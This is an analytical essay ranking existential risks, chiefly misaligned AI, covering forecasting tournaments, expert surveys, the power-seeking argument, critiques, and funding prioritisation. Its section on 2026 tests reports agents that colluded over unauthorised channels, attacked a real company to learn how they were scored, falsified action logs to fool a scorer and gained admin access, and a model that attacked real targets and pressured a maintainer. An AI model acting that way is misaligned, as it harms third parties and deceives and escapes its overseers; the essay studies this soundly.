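Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

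Experts made less accurate forecasts about green technology than superforecasters did. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also compares participants with two simple rules. One was to predict that nothing would change, and the other was to predict that current trends would continue. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

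The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but the results give no general reason to prefer either the worried participants or the calm ones.

The mistakes about AI are more useful. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. AI has since progressed faster than they expected, so by their own reasoning their original figure was probably too low. Even 1% is well below the AI experts' 6% on the same assumption. An expert who was right about how fast AI would learn mathematics could still be wrong about how dangerous it will be.

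All of these forecasts date from before the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### What 272 AI experts ranked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts which of 24 risks from AI were the most serious. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began the study, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

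For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures, and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts. They also used scales from 1 to 5 to rate different groups' vulnerability to each risk and responsibility for dealing with it. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

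These were the five most severe risks without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
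| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The severity scores are so close that the order within the top five means very little. The categories also overlap. For example, competition between developers is a risk factor for some of the other dangers on the list. Misaligned AI has its own category outside the top five, with about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, but "dangerous capabilities" also covers harm from misaligned systems. Its rank therefore doesn't reliably show how worried the experts were about misaligned AI.

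The experts judged each of the 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm, even with practical measures in place. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy, so a catastrophic harm need not be an existential one. Ord doesn't consider COVID-19 an existential risk, for example, though by his figures it may have killed over 25 million people. The financial threshold is even lower. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it when they found that some AI risks already did more damage than that every year.

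A single scale for so many kinds of harm also groups very different outcomes together. A permanent authoritarian regime could count as an existential catastrophe, but it falls in the same top level as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues accept that such a regime might belong with something more like 100 million deaths. They also warn against combining the 24 probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are probably correlated.

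The study ranks AI risks only against each other, not against nuclear war or pandemics, so it can't show whether AI deserves more attention than either. The 2022 tournament did compare AI with those risks, but it used a much higher threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths. Its AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.35%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

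### How good are the methods?

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that no method was best on all four of their criteria, which were rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness of the results for policy.

The easiest method to use is the doomsday argument, which needs no evidence about any particular danger. In one version, you assume that you are equally likely to be living at any point in human history. You then have a 2.5% chance of living in the last 2.5% of it. If humanity has existed for 200,000 years, the last 2.5% would begin when about 5,100 years remained, so the chance of extinction within 5,100 years is about 2.5%. Other versions put the chance of extinction in the next century alone at 20%. Beard, Rowe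 and Fox gave these arguments their lowest score on everything except ease of use. The arguments also don't help compare AI with other risks, because they estimate the chance of extinction from any cause.

Historical records give better estimates when an event has happened often enough. Researchers can count asteroid impacts, or use the sizes of past influenza pandemics to estimate the chance of a far larger one. For events with no precedent, they can multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, as Clare did for war. Neither approach works well for misaligned AI, because there are no past catastrophes to count and people disagree about the probability of nearly every step.

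The remaining source is expert judgement, which Beard, Rowe and Fox wanted the field to collect in more structured ways, including Delphi studies. They also found that researchers often kept citing weak estimates when better ones existed. The tournament and the study of 272 experts are much closer to the structured approach they wanted. So far, better methods have made the disagreement about AI clearer but have not reduced it.

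### Who answers, and how the question is worded

People who agree to spend months forecasting existential risks may not be typical of their professions. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The Delphi study has a similar problem, because some experts nominated themselves and each rated only the risks in their own specialties, which they may have chosen because those risks worried them. The respondents to a February 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders, whose median estimate was 25%, also worked on the subject professionally.

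Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from about 50% to 70%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

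The questions differed slightly. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and had them choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank. Most of the difference in results probably comes from who answered, but the wording may have added to it. The ranges also exaggerate the change in people's estimates. The median moved up by one range, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, and none of the ten people who called themselves experts raised theirs.

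Wording can have far larger effects when probabilities are small. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. People may associate odds with lotteries, and percentages with events like elections, where most answers fall between 5% and 95%. An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be much less susceptible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would reduce an estimate of 3% to 0.003%.

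Published estimates can also anchor later ones. Anyone who has read Ord's table may start from its 10% for AI and adjust a little. Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates in a database and warned that they were probably not independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or discussed the subject with each other.

Forecasters usually learn from finding out when they were wrong, but nobody gets that feedback about extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

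### Why use such rough numbers?

Judging a risk involves guesswork even when no one states a number. Karger points out that a politician who calls for rules on AI is already assuming the risk is large enough to matter. Stating a figure lets other people see that assumption and argue with it. Ord gave his estimates for much the same reason. He thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

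Beard, Rowe and Fox add that some decisions require comparing risks. For example, a government that restricts a technology may reduce one risk and increase another, so it has to judge which effect is larger, even if it never writes down a probability.

A decision may also depend less on the exact probability than people expect. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on the risks, superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI was getting too little money at the time, even if it shouldn't get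 the most overall.

Rough estimates are least useful for comparing risks with similar probabilities. The choice of respondents or the wording of a question could easily produce a gap between 2% and 3%. It is much harder to dismiss the gap in Ord's table between AI, at 10%, and asteroids, at 0.0001%.

### Which rankings hold across sources

The most consistent result is that AI ranks above nuclear war as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe. Ord, the superforecasters and the tournament's experts all ranked them this way, as did participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The participants' median estimates, recorded in Aird's database, were 5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war. These groups had read and influenced one another to some extent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

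Estimates of the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are also consistently low, and this agreement is based on astronomy, geology and humanity's long record of survival as well as on opinion.

The estimates differ on whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the greater risk. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and the 2008 participants thought them twice as likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Part of their gap with Ord may arise because existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. But Ord doesn't attribute nearly all of his pandemic risk to collapse, so they probably also disagree about how dangerous engineered pandemics are.

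Rankings of technologies that don't exist yet can change a great deal, and AI has not always been alone at the top. In 2008 the participants gave weapons made with nanotechnology the same 5% as AI. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology, dystopias and several other dangers together at 2%.

Estimates differ more on the size of the risk from AI than on its rank among existential risks. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, put existential risk from misaligned AI at 0.05% over the next century, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He put the risk from engineered pandemics even lower, at 0.0002%, but said nobody should take his estimates very seriously.

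The ranking also depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. Going by the superforecasters' figures, someone would start with nuclear war if they wanted to prevent the deaths of a tenth of humanity, but with AI if they wanted to prevent extinction.

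## Why do many researchers put misaligned AI first, and what is said against it?

Researchers who rank misaligned AI above every other existential risk have no past catastrophes to count, so they rely on an argument. It has four premises:

1. Companies or governments will soon build AI systems that can plan, act by themselves and outperform people at most mental work.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.
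3. Gaining power and resisting correction would help these systems achieve their goals, so some of them would try to do both.
4. If they succeeded, people could never regain control.

Ord would count that loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if many people survived.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a well-known version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070. One premise is that people will be able to build such systems, and another is that they will have strong incentives to. Carlsmith also includes the premise that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Some people deny this, for example because they think whatever replaced humanity might be wiser and more numerous.

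Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of these steps, as Clare did for war, and gets a risk above 10%. Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached answers that differed by a factor of about a million, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

### The reasons for each premise

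The premise about capability has become much easier to believe since Ord wrote his book. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the overall estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many people now expect this within a decade. AI agents already do an important part of the engineering behind new AI systems. If each generation helped build a better one, abilities could rise very quickly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

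Sceptics of an intelligence explosion answer that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which is a good reason to doubt that the economy would change overnight. The argument for putting misaligned AI first doesn't depend on such an explosion, though a rapid rise in AI abilities would leave people less time to notice mistakes.

The premise about goals starts from the fact that developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which can differ from the behaviour they want. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

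These are trivial mistakes in simple systems, and the researchers could see them. A similar mistake in an advanced system might be much harder to find. People still struggle to understand how such systems work internally, and a system has a reason to hide goals that its developers would want to remove.

The premise about power rests on the idea of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources and survival, would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. For example, a system trying to cure a disease can't do so after someone has switched it off.

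Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical result along these lines in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world, each of which gives it some reward. They define the agent's power in a state s as:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might care about. An agent therefore has a lot of power if it is well placed to achieve many different goals.

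In this model, the agent can't move to another state once it is switched off. Suppose it can end up in any of four states, including being switched off, each with a different reward. If the rewards are assigned at random, being switched off will have the highest reward only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which options that keep more states open tend to be best.

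The last premise, that people couldn't regain control, depends on how capable the systems are. People recover from most disasters because the cause goes away or they learn to deal with it. AI systems that had taken control would remain, and they would have a reason to stop people from regaining it. They could also copy themselves, so they might outnumber people as well as outthink them.

### Comparison with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

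Misaligned AI differs from the other dangers near the top of researchers' lists mainly in five ways. The entries below are rough judgements, and those for AI assume a system as capable as the one in the argument.

| | Misaligned AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it adapt to defences? | Yes, by planning | Attackers can plan, and pathogens can evolve | Governments can plan, but smoke and fallout can't | No |
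| Could survivors rebuild? | Perhaps not, if AI stayed in control | Probably, if enough people survived | Probably | Probably |
| How much warning would there be? | Failures in weaker systems, but a capable one might hide its goals | Perhaps none before the first cases | Decades of near misses, then perhaps minutes | Decades of measurements |
| How soon could it come? | Within years or decades | Within years or decades, as the technology spreads | Any day | Worst effects over decades or centuries |
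| How does it affect other risks? | The race to build it could cause a war, and AI could help people make weapons | Could weaken governments and cause conflict | Could leave survivors exposed to a second disaster | Uses up willingness to cooperate |

Adaptation matters because it can undo work on defences. A capable AI system could look for the weakest safeguard, and could behave well until it expected misbehaviour to succeed. A virus may evolve to escape a vaccine, but it can't anticipate the next one. Smoke from burning cities behaves in ways scientists can model, and it won't change in response to a food stockpile designed for a nuclear winter.

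Recovery matters even more to someone concerned with humanity's long-term potential. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, survivors would face terrible conditions but no opponent trying to stop them from recovering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Forecasters expect an AI catastrophe to be worse. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity.

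Misaligned AI doesn't rank first on every criterion. A nuclear war could start today with existing weapons, while the kind of AI system these researchers worry about has yet to be built. Someone who cared mainly about the next five years might reasonably start with nuclear weapons. The amount of warning each risk would give is also hard to compare. People can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems, which is an advantage over a secret biological weapon, but good behaviour in tests might be weak evidence that an AI system is safe.

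AI ranks first mainly because it could adapt and because recovery would be difficult. Both features follow from the premises about power and lost control, so the comparison is not separate evidence for the ranking. If those premises are wrong, AI accidents should be more like other industrial accidents, which people can investigate and correct.

The effort to build AI could also raise the risk of war, even before any system escapes control. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

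Rivals would also find it hard to judge who was ahead, because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles and planes. Both sides might therefore go to war expecting to win. A country might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even from superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear could make a government quick to strike first.

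AI might also make peace easier, for example by monitoring arms agreements. But the interaction counts against one popular response to the danger, which is to try to build superintelligence before other countries do. A country that won this race could still lose control of what it had built. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a US push to build it first could provoke the race that the United States fears.

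### What happened in two tests in 2026

Until recently, most evidence of AI systems pursuing unintended goals came from toy examples like the tomato plants. Two incidents in July 2026 involved some of the most advanced models, as well as real people and companies outside the tests.

In the larger incident, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The independent evaluator METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do.

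Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, but they still wanted a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

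About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases METR found were small trials, and the falsifications were meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI hadn't included the check they were meant to fool.

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project and pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its publicly released models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment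 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model caused no real-world harm.

One possible excuse is that the model thought everyone involved was fictional. In its first report, in August, UK AISI couldn't be certain how strongly the model believed this. The institute's researchers then ran simulated versions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

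Both incidents support the premise that advanced systems can pursue goals their developers did not intend. They also support a weak form of the premise about power, because the OpenAI agents sought more access to computer systems in order to achieve something else. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

Readable reasoning can help with oversight, but only if somebody reads it in time. METR could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents had written out their reasoning, often quite openly. But there was so much of it that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

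None of this comes close to showing that AI systems would take over the world. The OpenAI agents were pursuing a passing score, a far more limited goal than lasting power over humanity. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would be much more informative about the risk of takeover.

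### Would a system that could use power try to take over?

Thorstad thinks the usual argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to what a system would do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
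- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Instrumental convergence directly supports only the claim that power is useful. The argument for existential risk depends on a far stronger claim, that AI would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid, for example, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

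Thorstad argues that the fact that AI systems may be misaligned isn't enough to establish a risk of existential catastrophe, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause an existential catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering them. Examples of agents wearing buckets or leaving chests unopened don't show that future systems will be anything like this.

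Thorstad also thinks modern language models are less likely to make such crude mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad presented this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026, it replied that it would never do this because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He expects systems trained on a wide range of material to misunderstand their goals less often, much as people do.

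This part of the objection looks weaker after the incidents of 2026. A model's answers show that it can tell right from wrong, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model could give the right answer and then attack anyway. The OpenAI agents also recognised that their actions were unethical. Understanding morality is not enough if training has taught a system to put its task first. Still, cheating on a test at a stranger's expense is much less extreme than giving everyone cancer, so the incidents don't refute Thorstad's point about degree.

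His criticism of Turner and colleagues is more technical. He imagines replacing the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network that the agent can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains so many states that, by Turner and colleagues' own theorem, most ways of assigning rewards now favour going there.

If real agents would go to Dreamland, developers can easily make them harmless. If a clever agent would instead realise that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do, and we can infer little from the theorem about whether they would resist being switched off.

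The theorem also counts goals an agent might have had, as though training produced goals at random. Thorstad compares this to someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, since robbery, blackmail and murder are all possible too. But that doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because upbringing shaped their values, as training shapes an AI system's.

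This seems right, so the theorem should carry little weight by itself. But training that isn't random can still push in a dangerous direction. Companies want agents that keep working on long tasks despite obstacles, and OpenAI called the main model in its incident a "highly-persistent internal model". An agent that learns to get round obstacles may come to treat a safeguard as another obstacle. METR didn't study how the behaviour arose, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

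A better reply to Thorstad is that the argument may not need "a wide range" of agents to seek catastrophic power. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. If companies deploy thousands of very capable systems, one in a thousand seeking power this way might be enough to cause a catastrophe. People might use the other systems to stop it, but how well that would work depends partly on whether those systems would side with people. The agents in the OpenAI test were inclined to help each other.

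Another reply is that a danger can be large even if the argument for it is weak. Ord puts the probability for misaligned AI at 10%, but even at 1% it would rank well above nuclear war by his figures. Thorstad would answer that so much public concern needs an equally strong argument. He adds that doubts about AI would strengthen the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change instead.

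Thorstad's objection most weakens confident predictions of doom, which need every step to be close to certain. It does less to weaken the case for ranking misaligned AI first, because estimates for the other existential risks are low too. But it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who gives misaligned AI a high probability. They should be able to explain why training would produce systems that care so little about what happens to people, and the usefulness of power doesn't explain this.

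### Might people with AI be just as dangerous?

Other critics agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but think people are at least as likely to be responsible. A 2019 survey asked AI researchers to divide the risk among several scenarios. According to Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, in the median answers about 40% of the probability fell under war, misuse and "other" rather than AI takeover. The researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

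Martin examines catastrophes that result mainly from people's decisions about how to use AI, and rates their plausibility and severity:

| Type of catastrophe | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War that AI causes or makes worse | Moderate | High |
| Lasting worldwide totalitarian rule | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay that leaves civilisation fragile | High | Moderate to low |

Martin considers war the biggest threat of the three. New technologies have often done their worst damage in wars, whereas no AI system has taken over a country. In the near term, the most worrying weapons are engineered diseases and cyberattacks, because they could do great damage and AI makes them available to more people.

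AI-enabled human takeover is a serious rival to misaligned AI for top priority because it doesn't depend on AI having unintended goals. Many people in history have wanted unlimited power. Obedient AI would free such people from relying on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides, so success at alignment could make this danger worse. Governments might also adopt intrusive surveillance for a good reason, such as catching terrorists who use AI, and then extend it until nobody could resist them.

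People who put misaligned AI first can reply that a human ruler would probably want at least some people to survive, and that regimes can weaken or change when a ruler dies. Martin also points out that totalitarian states are rare. But AI could help a regime outlast its founder, so this reply gives more reason to doubt that a human ruler would cause extinction than to doubt that a dictatorship could become permanent.

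A more convincing reply is that a takeover by people could turn into one by AI. Someone who seized power using systems they did not fully understand would depend on those systems completely, so a would-be dictator needs alignment to work at least as much as anyone else does. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about countries, arguing that a superintelligent system that escaped control might itself become the dominant power.

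War and terrorism also leave more room for recovery, for the reasons given above. None of this shows how the probabilities compare. Martin's ratings don't settle that either, since Martin describes them as initial intuitions meant to pick out scenarios for further study.

### The estimate that divides a 12% risk in two

The 2023 contest essay estimates that if developers create artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there is about a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to it. Loss of control over an AI system accounts for almost exactly half of that chance.

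The calculation starts from two Metaculus forecasts. Users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe. The essay also takes a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

Chance of an AI catastrophe: 38% × 46% ≈ 17%

Chance if AGI arrives by 2070: 17% ÷ 65% ≈ 26%

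The division works only if an AI catastrophe can't happen without AGI by 2070, which is doubtful for something like an engineered disease.

The essay then sorts the futures that contain an AI catastrophe into 16 groups. They differ in whether competition is intense, whether progress is fast, whether one superintelligent system or several emerge, and whether AI is aligned. Each group gets an estimate of how often people would lose control, and of how often the damage would be permanent. Together these give:

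| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The essay estimates that about 63% of catastrophes from loss of control would be permanent, compared with 36% of other AI catastrophes. It therefore agrees that losing control would be unusually hard to recover from. But it considers the other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that AI made worse, nearly twice as likely, so the two groups contribute equally to the risk of permanent catastrophe.

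That balance depends on guesses, such as the essay's estimate that 35% of AI catastrophes involve loss of control. If the share were 45% and everything else stayed the same, the existential risk would be 7.4% from loss of control and 5.1% from other causes. With a share of 25%, the figures would be 4.1% and 6.9%. The essay uses single best guesses rather than ranges, and warns that a proper analysis of the uncertainty might overturn its main conclusion.

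The essay's 12% also gets little support from the similar Metaculus figure it cites. That figure comes from multiplying the 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by the 68% chance that one would kill nearly everyone, and the essay's own total starts from the same 17%, so the two are not independent. The Metaculus figure also doesn't assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and would be about 18% if it did.

Even if the halves are equal, misaligned AI could still be the largest single danger, because the other half combines several catastrophes. AI's lead would be smaller, though. Without the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, the essay's estimate for loss of control falls from 5.7% to about 3.7%, close to Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics. Some of the risk in the other half would also overlap with existing estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

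### What the label "AI risk" hides

By the essay's estimates, perfectly successful alignment research would still leave about half of the 12% "AI risk", and might increase that half if obedient systems proved useful to terrorists and dictators. The essay recommends that Open Philanthropy do more about this remaining risk, for example by persuading governments to allow more time before they launch nuclear weapons.

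Grey and Segerie divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as gradual disempowerment, arise from the way AI changes society, without anyone intending harm or any one system misbehaving. The categories need different remedies. For example, better training might fix a model's goals but still leave a few companies with too much power.

Remedies can also conflict. For example, surveillance that catches terrorists can help keep a dictator in power. When "AI risk" has a single budget, people make such choices without having to defend them.

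The categories overlap in practice, as Grey and Segerie accept. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into one category. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents with goals nobody intended, but a faulty test and poor isolation also contributed. Competition between developers raises the risk in every category, so reducing that competition could help with all of them.

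The label also makes estimates harder to compare. The essay's 12% covers every kind of AI catastrophe, whereas Ord's 10% may leave out cases where people use obedient AI to take power, so the two similar figures may not measure the same risk.

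## Which criteria turn a ranking of risks into a priority?

Even if misaligned AI is the largest existential risk, the next dollar might do more good if spent on a different one. A smaller risk may be easier to reduce, or so few people may be working on it that the easiest improvements are still available. Researchers usually compare risks on three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would reduce the risk) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it).

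According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the criteria a mathematical form, which 80,000 Hours later used.

### Three ratios that multiply

The formula has three parts:

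- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, or per extra hour of research, because the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel. For an existential risk, the good done is a reduction in total existential risk, so importance is the risk's contribution to that total.

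The product is true by definition, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, so it can't by itself show what more work would achieve. To estimate that, researchers have to assume how returns change as effort grows. They usually assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the one before.

Here is an invented example with two risks:

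| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 points | 1 point |
| Share removed by doubling the effort | 1% | 10% |
| Points removed by doubling the effort | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Current spending | $200 million | $20 million |
| Points removed by the next $1 million | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

Doubling the effort on either risk reduces it by 0.1 points, but this costs $200 million for A and only $20 million for B. An extra dollar spent on B therefore does ten times as much good as one spent on A, even though A is ten times as large a risk.

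B's advantage would shrink as it received more money. If each doubling kept removing 0.1 points, an extra dollar would do equal good on both risks once B also had $200 million. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) make a similar point about existential risk as a whole. The usual arguments support spending more than the world does now, but they don't show how quickly the benefits would decline if the world spent, say, 2% of its GDP on the problem.

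Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when a field contains many separate problems, some far harder than others. Cotton-Barratt imagines researchers who solve the easiest problems first. If about as many problems need $1 million as need $10 million or $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending solves about the same number.

He also tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, assuming that researchers worked on all of them at once. When total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of extra work fell to about a quarter of what it had been. With logarithmic returns it would have fallen to a fifth, so the approximation was fairly good.

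The assumption that each doubling of spending does about the same amount of good can fail badly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have changed the chance of vaccinating the world, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have changed it a lot. The assumption also can't be applied to a problem that nobody has worked on, because current spending is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

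People can also get a misleading answer by changing the definition of the problem halfway through. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 guide to these rough calculations, warns against using a broad definition for importance and a narrow one for neglectedness. If someone included wars and dictatorships when estimating the size of "AI risk" but counted only technical alignment research as effort against it, AI risk would look more neglected than it is.

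### Ord's rule of proportion

Ord uses the same three criteria in *The Precipice*, but first asks how the whole world should ideally divide its effort. He answers that if the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, each should get resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. By his estimates, the world would then spend about $33 on engineered pandemics and $100 on misaligned AI for every $1 it spent on nuclear war.

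The rule follows from logarithmic returns in a few steps. Write I for the size of a risk, T for the share that a doubling of effort removes, and R for the resources it already gets. The good done by an extra dollar is then proportional to:

I × T ÷ R

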